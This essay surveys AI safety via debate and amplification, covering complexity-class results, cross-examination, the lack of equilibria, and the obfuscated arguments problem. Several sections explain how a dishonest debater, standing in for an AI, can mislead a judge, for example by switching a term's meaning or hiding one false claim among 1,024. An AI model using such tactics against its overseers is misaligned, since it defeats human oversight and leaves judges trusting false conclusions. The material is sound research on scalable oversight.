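The equivalence holds for trees of polynomial depth. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) examines what happens without that limit. His version of amplification, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person with access to that model.

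Hubinger assumes that the person can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and can consult an arbitrarily powerful model during training. A method "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The person may be unable to verify the answer, but would have reason to trust it if they knew the model was optimal.

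Six days later, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* raised three of the methods, including amplification with weak HCH, from PSPACE to EXP. The updated list includes these methods:

| Method | Class it can access |
|---|---|
| Imitating the person's own answers | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH, whose copies exchange plain text | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Strong HCH, whose messages can point to stored text of any length | R, the problems that some program is sure to solve eventually |

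These are lower bounds, so a method might be able to do more.

The first proof for weak HCH reached only PSPACE. Hugh receives the complete state of a program, carries out one step, and passes the new state to a copy of himself. This fails for EXP because the program's memory may be too large to write in a message. The second proof uses smaller questions, such as which symbol is under the program's reading head, or *j* places away from it, after step *i*. Hugh can answer by asking a few similar questions about step *i* − 1. The questions stay short because a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 bits to write.

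However, a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs a tree about 2¹⁰⁰ levels deep, so training that added one level per round would never finish. The result describes what an optimal model would do if we had one.

One commenter on the first post argued that this undermines the safety case. If P is smaller than PSPACE and physical machines can solve only problems in P, no machine can play these optimal strategies, so arguments about optimal models wouldn't establish that any model we can build is safe. Another commenter replied that nobody expects trained models to be optimal, but that it's still useful to know what a method would do at its optimum. This second commenter also doubted the assumption about the person, because a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, though that problem is in P.

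In these proofs, Hugh only follows the rules of a program, so any other careful person would give the same answers. The proofs show how much the tree can compute, but they are no reason to think its answer to a moral question would reflect Hugh's judgment.

### Judging one small piece

Each person in the tree sees only one consultation. A debate judge who can follow only three statements out of 100 is in a similar position. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can judge a Go game this way, by checking that each move is legal and then looking at the final score. This works because the board shows everything that matters for the next move, but a statement in a debate often leaves out context needed to judge the next one.

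*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how this problem arose in 2019, when people debated physics questions before judges who knew less physics. The rules narrowed each debate to one claim, and the judge decided mainly on the final round. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, and the ice and air together if the opponent denied that the tub would overflow, so each claim was defensible by itself. The judge could read earlier rounds for context, but briefly explaining the switch didn't reliably work. The researchers introduced cross-examination partly to deal with this.

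The free-functor example from 2018 raises a different worry, because the judge can check the inference by its form but accepts the premises only because both debaters do. Barnes and colleagues likewise tell judges to treat agreed claims as true. HCH has no experts to vouch for the premises, so Hugh's copies would have to learn some category theory, a few minutes at a time.

Irving and colleagues see more difficulty with concepts that people use well but can't formalize. A doctor may recognize that a patient is too frail for surgery but be unable to state a rule for it. A judge who has never treated patients can't check that conclusion by its form. An argument may also depend on a method of reasoning that the judge doesn't know, and it may be impossible to convince the judge that the method is sound.

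One reply is that the debaters can admit ignorance. Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To win, Bob must then name an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. If the judge rewards justified claims of ignorance, debate need not produce a false answer to a question beyond the judge's understanding. But debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know.

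### Weighing the evidence together

Some conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debater can attack any one of them for being weak. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters state how confident they are in each point. An opponent can then attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

Even if the judge knows how confident to be in each point, they still need to know how the points combine. Suppose five reviews praise a hotel, and each would double the odds on its own that the hotel is good. If the odds start out even and the reviews are independent, the five together raise them to 32 to 1. If four reviewers copied the fifth, the odds are only 2 to 1. A debater can raise the issue of copying as a separate claim, so the debate can still reach the right answer. But the judge has to understand why copying matters, which they can't learn from any single review.

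Barnes mentioned a harder case to Filan, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data. The judge can't check this without going through all the data, and there may be no step-by-step argument for the debaters to examine.

### Why a debater would explain anything

Demski questioned whether judges would reward debaters for splitting up a problem. He imagined a judge who can add only two numbers and two debaters who disagree about the sum of a long list. The first says 92 and gives no reasons. The second says 91, adding 50 for the first half of the list to 41 for the second half. The first calls this a lie and still gives no reasons. If judges vote for the answer they find more probable, they may side with the first debater, who chose first and so could pick the true answer. The second debater's explanation only adds more claims to attack.

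Christiano replied with a rule for the judge. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its author could have defended it in a slightly shorter debate. If someone challenges it, a shorter debate about that statement alone decides the whole debate. Under this rule, a debater who gives reasons beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges the opponent's. The first debater now has to dispute either 50 or 41, and the argument continues until the judge can add the two numbers that remain.

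This restores the incentive to explain, but it requires the judge to believe claims they haven't checked. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training. He wrote that the open research question was basically how much a judge can infer from an answer that survives a debate of a given length. In his follow-up, Demski found it strange to ask people to accept claims about huge computations until someone refutes them. He expected debate to solve only problems in NP if judges assess each claim on its merits. He was also unsure that HCH was the right standard for debate to approximate.

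### Whether the judge would accept the conclusion as their own

According to Christiano and colleagues, the standard for a good answer in amplification comes from how the person combines the subanswers, which usually involves both facts and values, and not from an outside measure. The Hugh at the top of the vacation tree weighs the heat against the price himself. A debate judge might decide only whether it is January and accept the rest of the argument because neither debater chose to dispute it.

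Christiano pointed out that if debate works, a judge who knows this will honestly agree with the result. But the judge agrees because they trust the procedure, just as someone might believe a company's accounts because a good auditor found no errors. The judge may have no view of their own about how the considerations fit together.

Accepting every step also doesn't commit the judge to the conclusion. If an argument has 100 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is about 37%. A thoughtful person may treat an unacceptable conclusion as a reason to reject a premise. HCH allows this because the Hugh at the top sees the subanswers and can ask more questions. The 2019 debate rules did not, because the result of the last small dispute decided the whole debate. Christiano described a later version in which the debaters return to the original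 question after settling a subclaim and can make new arguments.

Demski's follow-up gives a reason to think debate could catch a conclusion the judge would disown. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome badly violates a person's values, there is some way to explain to that person why. Demski considers this hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false. He also assumes that every bad argument has a flaw someone can explain. If both assumptions hold, and the explanations are short enough for the debate, a strong opponent can tell the judge what is wrong with the conclusion and answer any misleading defense of it. A conclusion that survives would be the judge's own in the limited sense that nobody could give the judge a good reason to reject it, even though the judge never thought the whole argument through.

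## Cross-examination and the step from PSPACE to NEXP

The 2018 theorem assumes that a claim keeps the same meaning throughout a debate. If Alice says that there are 12 primes up to 32, her claim means the same thing whichever half of the range Bob disputes. Barnes and colleagues found in 2019 that claims in ordinary English don't keep a fixed meaning in this way. Their remedy, cross-examination, also extends the theorem.

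The researchers took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, and wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with smart judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge questions, as one did when asked about ice that had frozen unevenly, by asking what "the density varying" meant and then posing a new question. So the researchers tightened the rules. In each round a debater had 250 characters for a claim and two to four supporting claims, the opponent objected, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. This tied the dishonest debater to a particular sentence, but the sentence could still have several meanings.

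### What "the iceberg's displacement" means

An iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub filled to the brim. The air escapes. Does the water spill over? It doesn't, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. Alice argues that it does, in two steps:

1. The iceberg sinks lower, so the iceberg's displacement increases.
2. If the iceberg's displacement increases, the water spills over.

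Suppose the ice weighs 920 kilograms and contains a 100-liter air bubble that is entirely below the waterline. The iceberg displaces 920 liters of water, 820 with ice and 100 with air. Once water fills the bubble, the ice alone displaces 920 liters.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before | After | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 820 liters | 920 liters | True | False, because water replaces the air |
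| Ice and air | 920 liters | 920 liters | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true, but once Bob attacks a step, Alice can choose the meaning that makes it true. The debate then narrows to that step, and the judge finds that Alice is right about it.

The judge can't rule against everyone who is vague, because Bob's claims are vague too. If the phrase had only two meanings, Bob could ask which one Alice intended before choosing a step. The problem is serious when the debaters would need more text to settle the meaning than the judge has time to read. Alice then always has at least two meanings left to choose from.

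The game value is wrong in this example because the judge sees too little of the argument at once, even if the judge makes no mistakes about the physics. Someone who could keep both steps and all the definitions in mind would reject Alice's argument, so the idealized verdict is correct.

### Questioning a saved copy

In cross-examination, Bob picks something Alice wrote and questions a copy of her saved at the moment she wrote it. Each question and each answer can be up to 200 characters. Bob may ask perhaps ten times and quote whichever answer helps him most. The judge reads only what Bob quotes, so the other questions take none of the judge's time.

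The copy doesn't know which step Bob will attack. If he asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air, Alice's options are all bad:

- If her copies say that it means the ice only, Bob quotes this and attacks step 2.
- If they say that it includes the air, he attacks step 1.
- If they disagree with each other, he shows the judge the contradiction.

Alice might also refuse to choose, for example by saying that neither description is right. Bob can rephrase the question, and if she keeps evading it, he can quote her evasions when she next relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but thought that any strategy that defeated cross-examination would probably mix evasion with inconsistency.

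Another example uses primes. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", so she has counted 5 twice. Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between" using the symbols for "greater than" and "equal to". If the second range starts above 5, it contains only one prime, 7. If it includes 5, the two ranges overlap and Alice can't simply add the counts.

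With a language model, developers don't even need to save a copy. They can delete the earlier messages from the text the model reads and ask it again, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

### Substitutes for copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a person, as Barnes remarked to Filan, so human debaters need a substitute. Barnes and colleagues describe two.

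One option is to replay part of the debate. If Alice answers a question differently from how Bob expected, the debate returns to the round he asked about, Alice commits to an answer, and they continue from there. Once they finish a debate without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer they wanted to use, which is as good as having made the opponent commit in advance. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

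In the other substitute, Alice and Bob each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, he can challenge her answer. Alice's partner then returns, reads the debate only up to the disputed claim, and answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins.

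Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested the team version when they published it, and readers found problems. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects the judge to rule against it should always issue a challenge. One reader suggested using only yes-or-no questions and giving Bob the win if Alice and her partner disagree. But Alice and her partner could agree beforehand to answer "yes" to every question, and an honest pair might disagree on a sufficiently obscure one.

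The researchers reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. That is encouraging, but these rules only approximate the version that the theory describes.

### A computation too large to write down

In the halving debate about a program, Alice writes down the program's complete state at the midpoint. She can do this if the state has 100 bits. But if the program runs for 2ⁿ steps and uses about 2ⁿ bits of memory, no judge could read even one state when n is 100. Alice can then only describe the midpoint loosely and supply single bits when Bob asks.

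At first, Bob can work out which half to dispute by asking for a single bit. The starting state is known, so only one midpoint can follow from it, and Alice's false ending needs a different one. Bob asks for a bit where the two midpoints differ. After another split, however, Alice may have only described the states at both ends of the disputed stretch, and exponentially many states may fit each description. She can then defend the first half with one version of the midpoint and the second half with another, even if no single version fits both, and Bob can't ask enough questions to stop her. The midpoint plays the same role as "the iceberg's displacement" in the tub example.

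Cross-examination lets Bob find the error as follows:

1. Alice claims that the program ends in "yes", when it really ends in "no". We save a copy of her at this point.
2. The copy could answer a question about any bit of any state. Taken together, these answers would fill a table with one row for each step. Nobody writes the table down, but Bob is a copy of the same model and knows what Alice would answer.
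3. The table begins with the right starting state and ends in "yes". Since a correct run ends in "no", at least one row doesn't follow from the row above it.
4. Bob steers the halving debate to that row, which takes n rounds.
5. A single bit in the row depends on only a few bits in the row above. Bob points to a bit that is wrong, and Alice has to give the values of all the bits involved.
6. If she gives the values from the table, the judge sees that they break the program's rules. If she changes one, Bob asks the saved copy for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

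If Alice's copies answer partly at random, Bob repeats the question until he gets an answer that contradicts her. For n = 100, he needs only about 200 bits to tell the judge where the error is, 100 for the row and 100 for the position within it.

### Why this reaches NEXP

The program above follows fixed rules, so the argument covers only EXP. NEXP also includes problems where somebody has to supply an exponentially long proof, such as coloring a network of 2ⁿ points described by a short program.

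Suppose Alice claims that a set of points can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points match. Bob names two linked points, and the judge asks one copy of Alice for the color of the first and another copy for the color of the second. Bob wins if the colors match. He can also win by asking several copies about the same point and getting different colors.

If a valid coloring exists, all of Alice's copies can use the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order, and she wins. If none exists, any coloring her copies use contains a bad link. Bob knows how they will answer, so he names that link. The judge reads two n-bit numbers, runs the short program to confirm that the points are linked, and compares their colors.

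In an ordinary debate, Alice would hear both questions and could choose a color for the second point that differs from the first. The copies can't do this because neither knows what the other was asked. Alice's strategy must therefore contain an answer for every point, and this list of answers is the exponentially long proof. Any problem in NEXP can be turned into a coloring problem of this kind, so the method covers the whole class.

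*Constraint Logic*, a framework for classifying games by difficulty, has the same two levels. Two-player games of polynomial length correspond to PSPACE, while team games of that length with hidden information correspond to NEXP. The copies of a cross-examined debater are like a team whose members can't see each other's information.

The method also resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The theorem MIP = NEXP, from around 1990, shows that a fast judge can settle every problem in NEXP by asking random questions of two provers with unlimited computing power, who can plan together but can't communicate once questioning begins. A random question about the coloring itself would almost never hit a single bad link among 2¹⁰⁰ points, so the provers must first translate the coloring into algebra that spreads any error widely, much as in Shamir's proof for a single prover. Cross-examination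 doesn't need the algebra because Bob knows where the bad link is. But it does need Bob to play optimally, while the judge in MIP can catch two lying provers without an opponent's help.

### What is provably beyond the judge

Plain debate lets a judge settle problems it couldn't settle alone only if P and PSPACE differ, which is unproved. The same benefit from cross-examination doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, because P is provably smaller than NEXP.

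The proof uses the question of whether a program, given its own text of length n, answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps. We can find out in exponential time by running the program. Suppose some polynomial-time program could also answer the question. We could alter that program to give the opposite answer and run it on its own text, padded with blank lines if necessary so that it finishes within the limit. It would then answer "yes" exactly when it doesn't, which is impossible. The question is therefore in EXP, and so in NEXP, but not in P.

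NP is provably smaller than NEXP too, so even a judge who could check short proofs from an adviser would need the debate. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is smaller than NEXP, so cross-examination may add nothing to plain debate in this sense. But if the two classes are equal, plain debate already goes beyond P.

The same result limits the debaters. The commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* doubted that any machine could play optimally, but had to assume that P is smaller than PSPACE. With NEXP, even without that assumption, no polynomial-time debater can play optimally on every question in the class, so the theorem relies on debaters that can't exist as well as an idealized judge.

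### Assumptions about the debaters

Barnes and colleagues raise the same worry. Their argument assumes the debaters can handle exponentially large objects and find flaws in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this leaves open whether real models could carry out the protocol, and whether the dishonest side gains an advantage once computing power is limited. For example, the dishonest side could make an argument too long for either debater to check.

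The proof also needs Bob to know how Alice would answer. A reader objected that copies of one model might not know the same things, because each could focus on its own side of the case. In reply, someone suggested running the debaters as two outputs of a single model so that they share its internal calculations, but conceded that such details were uncertain.

The researchers tell the judge that exactly one debater is being as truthful and helpful as possible, which often isn't true. They argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time under this instruction, then optimal play is honest and it doesn't matter how the judge rules between two liars. This is a good argument about optimal play, but training may begin with two liars, and they may never learn to be honest if the judge doesn't reliably reward the one who lies less. One reader thought catching lies would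 help, since the debater who lies more often will usually be caught sooner, but this depends on judges punishing lies about side issues. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also questions whether it is realistic to assume two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and studies protocols with a single prover instead.

A dishonest debater might also stall or cause enough confusion to force a draw. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination might create new ways to do this, but they expected to find such strategies by testing and to change the rules to exclude them.

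Even when the verdict is correct, the winner has some freedom over what else to tell the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a later form of cross-examination in which a debater estimates probabilities and the rules tolerate small errors. The debater can slant these estimates to reveal information about an unrelated question and still win. Each estimate reveals very little this way, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Optimal play may therefore determine the verdict but not what the judge comes to believe about other matters.

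### A game without an equilibrium

The most serious doubt about the proposed definition is that a debate with cross-examination may have no equilibrium, as Barnes and colleagues suspected. Alice wants her answers to be hard for Bob to predict, but all her copies must give the same answers.

One example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if their moves differ, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents can win by always playing paper. If its members choose at random, their moves differ two-thirds of the time. Against opponents who always play rock, the random team loses seven games in nine on average, six because its members' moves differ and one because both choose scissors. Every strategy loses to some other strategy, so the teams never reach a point where neither gains by changing.

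The coloring debate can have the same problem. If four points are all linked to each other, three colors aren't enough, so Alice's claim that they are is false. But she can choose which of the six links joins two points of the same color. Suppose Bob may challenge only one link, just as he could check only a tiny part of a huge network.

Bob always wins if he knows Alice's coloring, because he can name the bad link, while Alice always wins if she knows which link Bob will name, because she can put the bad one elsewhere. Bob can choose a link by rolling a die, which makes him right one time in six. But if Alice's copies each roll a die, they will give different colors for the same point, and Bob can expose them.

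Without an equilibrium, the game has no single value. Alice's false claim loses if she must choose her strategy first and Bob can respond to it, but it usually wins if Bob must choose first. "The verdict at optimal play" is therefore undefined until we say who chooses first. Some success criteria also become trivial to meet. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions, so a game with no equilibria would pass automatically.

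This problem also arises in games with imperfect recall, where players forget what they knew earlier. A debater whose copies don't share memories is much like such a player. These games may lack an equilibrium even when they are zero-sum (*Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall*, 2016), though a particular debate format might still have one. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives an exact condition for when an equilibrium exists in one class of these games.

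*Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes how teammates can randomize together by preparing several plans and using a shared signal, such as a clock, to pick one. If Alice's copies could share a secret die roll, the four-point debate would have an equilibrium, but her false claim would win five times in six. In a larger network of this kind, it would win almost every time. The proof for NEXP works because Bob can predict Alice's answers, and a secret die roll would prevent this.

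We could instead keep the proof and specify that Alice chooses her strategy first. The verdict is then correct, because if a valid coloring exists, Alice has a strategy that beats every opponent, and if none exists, Bob has a winning reply to any strategy she chooses. Li and colleagues describe a similar condition in an earlier protocol and consider it weaker than their own guarantee, under which honest play is best for each debater whatever the other does.

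Fixing the order defines an answer, but training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cites classic results that, when debaters repeatedly play a game with fixed payoffs, their average play approaches an equilibrium. That doesn't help if the copies can't carry out the average strategy together. Standard algorithms can settle on wrong strategies in games with imperfect recall, and debaters might also cycle between strategies, as the teams do when they move from rock to paper to scissors. A model's answer would then depend on when its developers stopped training it.

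## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

Cross-examination works because Bob knows which step of Alice's argument is wrong and only needs a way to hold her to it. The proofs can assume he knows this because they give both debaters unlimited computing power. Researchers who ran debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, and continued the work in 2020, came to doubt the assumption. They concluded that a dishonest debater can often choose an argument whose wrong step neither debater can find.

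### The physics debates and their rules

People who knew a lot of physics stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge. In each debate, one defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions from *Thinking Physics* that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood well, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the project could easily explain why.

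The first judges were workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, who read free-text debates. The researchers planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers hurried, and measuring small differences in accuracy takes many debates, so the researchers switched to the simpler target of over 90% correct verdicts. Later judges, from a site called Positly, had to answer all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them.

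Whenever the dishonest debater found a new way to win, the researchers looked for a rule to stop it. By the end of 2020 they had these:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodges questions | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | The debaters may also dispute which answer the claims support |
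| Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false | The judge picks the better of two answers |
| A word changes its meaning | Cross-examination |
| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question | A debater pays a little of their score to choose the next topic |
| Win-or-lose verdicts reward overconfidence | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities |

The last rule deals with cases like this one. A claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98%, while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge just picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, Alice wins 98 times in 100. Under this rule, her score is instead the logarithm of the ratio of her probability for that outcome to Bob's. She gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Over 100 such claims, she gains about 2 points from the true ones and loses more than 10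 on the false ones.

The rule that debaters give up points to choose a topic relies on a difference in what they know. As Barnes explained to Filan, a debater who knows of a real mistake can give up points several times, reach the mistake and win the points back. If the argument is sound, a debater who attacks it loses points each time and finds nothing.

Barnes had already met a case in 2019 where the honest side lacked this knowledge. She was playing both debaters on a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. According to the Bernoulli principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, as long as no energy is lost. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because without friction the two jets had to go equally far, or else somebody could build a perpetual motion machine.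 But she couldn't point to the faulty step, even though she was making the argument herself.

The rules were meant to avoid having the judge weigh the whole perpetual motion argument against the whole Bernoulli argument, because a judge who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to be good at comparing two large arguments.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the general problem and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest argument meets these conditions:

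- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Some honest arguments look just like arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find. Both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument is long, a few errors anywhere would invalidate it, and a random search would have almost no chance of finding them. The dishonest debater claims that the argument contains errors that nobody could be expected to locate.

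The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. That claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. Or the honest debater may know it is true from long experience with similar problems, which is hard to convey to the judge.

In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably isn't. The steps the judge checks will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one. If the judge trusts arguments that pass such checks, false conclusions win, but if the judge distrusts them, true conclusions lose. Buhl and colleagues write that the dishonest debater can also use this to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that this worried her as much as a dishonest win, because a method that always ends in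 a draw is unusable.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play could be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often create such a situation deliberately, in ordinary language, while appearing to argue honestly.

### A number that nobody knows how to factor

In the simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors other than itself. Bob correctly says that it does. He runs a fast test that identifies the number as composite, and he backs the test with a two-step proof. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right about composites.

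Alice says there are no such factors. She picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to be on either side.

The example needs a small repair. One of the two primes is below the square root of RSA-2048 and the other is above it. If X is below the square root, Bob knows that the larger prime is above X, so he can safely dispute Alice's second claim. Alice can prevent this by discussing only the numbers up to the square root, which is enough because every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.

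Bob now knows that one of the two claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could repeat this at every split and factor the number, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring. Guessing won't help him, because it takes about 1,024 halvings to get down to a single number. Alice can also make the same complaint about his proof, that one of its steps is wrong but she can't tell which.

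Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments are so different. Bob may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Alice's failure to find a mistake is then good evidence for the proof, while Bob's failure to find a factor gives the judge very little evidence. Once people recognize this type of argument, they can also forbid it.

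### One false claim among 1,024

A construction in formal logic hides the flaw without relying on a famous hard problem. Suppose that F is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a claim A that both debaters consider 50% likely and argues:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if the first, then the second", so the statement is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Because F is false, exactly one of Alice's claims is false. Her first claim is false if A is false, and her second is false if A is true, so Bob has to guess which.

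Alice can then split each of these claims again. To defend a claim P, she picks a new claim B that is also 50% likely, and argues that B ⇒ P and that (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P, which together imply P.

| P | B | B ⇒ P | (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True or false | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

A true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false claim. So after the second round of splitting, only one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four if the new claims are independent. If Alice had used B itself instead of B ⇒ P, a true claim could have produced a false one, and Bob would have had more flaws to find.

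After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims at the ends of the tree, and one of them is false. If Bob follows a single path, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim, because he has to guess correctly ten times in a row. If the judge checks 100 of the claims at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding the flaw. If all 100 are correct, a judge who initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one false claim should be only about 53% confident that it is sound.

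Statements like (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P would look strange in an ordinary debate, so Barnes and Christiano also give a method that works in everyday language. Alice looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely if her answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough that assuming it when it's false would help her case. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. If Bob disputes a subclaim that happens to be true, Alice is defending the truth. If he disputes the implication, she may assume the subclaim, even if it is false. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

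The prime-counting debate from 2018 has a similar weakness if Bob doesn't know every count. Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who know the total for a large range and can count small ranges exactly, but can only estimate the ranges in between. Suppose Alice's total is too high by 8 and she spreads the excess evenly over the two halves at each split. After three halvings, her count for each piece is too high by about 1, which is too small an error for Bob to detect by estimating. From then on, only one half of each wrong piece contains the error. If it takes 20 halvings to reach a range that the debaters can count, Bob has to guess which half contains the error at each of the other 17, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 131,072.

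### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano wrote obfuscated arguments for physics problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The flaws seemed hard to find without looking at every claim in the tree. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

They also drew parts of two honest arguments for comparison. One had around 30 claims, with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest gap between the two debaters' probabilities at the ends of its branches was 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is probably too much to ask of a person. A judge who misjudges a few claims in a hundred would make too many mistakes to detect the difference between the debaters.

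The evidence comes from examples that the researchers constructed, and they did not measure how often such arguments fool a judge. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works, and that they had mostly looked over the arguments and found them convincing. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically." The same reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics. Experiments with people might understate the problem, because AI systems could be better than people at building such arguments.

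*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes further, saying that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and that this suggests debaters are likely to end up obfuscating in some settings. The Bernoulli debate fits the claim that obfuscation emerged naturally, but it doesn't show how often trained models would obfuscate. In January 2021, Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* that he wasn't sure whether obfuscation would be a problem in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, still listed it as a problem for debate.

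### From PSPACE down to MA

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real debaters to have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate could work without it, because a model might understand a subject well enough to find its way through an exponentially large argument and show the judge only the part that matters. They later decided this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, we can trust only claims in MA, which have short proofs that are quick to check.

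The judge can rely on Bob's failure to find a flaw only if Bob would have found one. If the flaw could be anywhere, Bob has to be able to check the whole argument, and in polynomial time he can check only an argument of polynomial length. But then the debaters could write out their entire proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human checker go through them. Even calling this MA overstates what it achieves, since a short proof may exist that neither debater can find.

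This conclusion applies to the debate rules of 2020, and better rules may be possible. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate are later protocols meant to address the problem.

Barnes and Christiano argue that the limit also matters outside complexity theory. There are many questions on which an expert can justifiably be 90% confident, but far fewer on which the expert could, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts make the reasoning short, and the expert may trust them because of experience that nobody has written into an argument.

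The game value doesn't change, because with unlimited computing power Bob would name the one false claim among the 1,024, the judge would check it, and Alice would lose. In a plain debate, optimal play still gives a well-defined answer, and if the judge makes no mistakes, that answer is still the idealized verdict. But real debaters no longer reach it. Making both of them more powerful may not help, because Alice can then choose subclaims that are too hard even for the more powerful Bob.

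Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that near-optimal debaters, though they might sometimes miss an argument, would not mislead the judge on purpose. It is hard to say what "near-optimal" would mean in the factoring debate. Someone discussing *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) pointed out that the gap between having nothing and having found a prime factor is extremely wide. If Bob can't factor the number, he can only guess, however good he is at arguing.

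### Arguing that the argument is suspicious

A reader of *Debate update* suggested that Bob could start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but Bob may find his suspicion hard to justify. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without being able to say why. Barnes told Filan that she might be suspicious of a mechanics argument that used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judge in a debate is usually in that second position, so it doesn't help much if only the experts find an argument suspicious.

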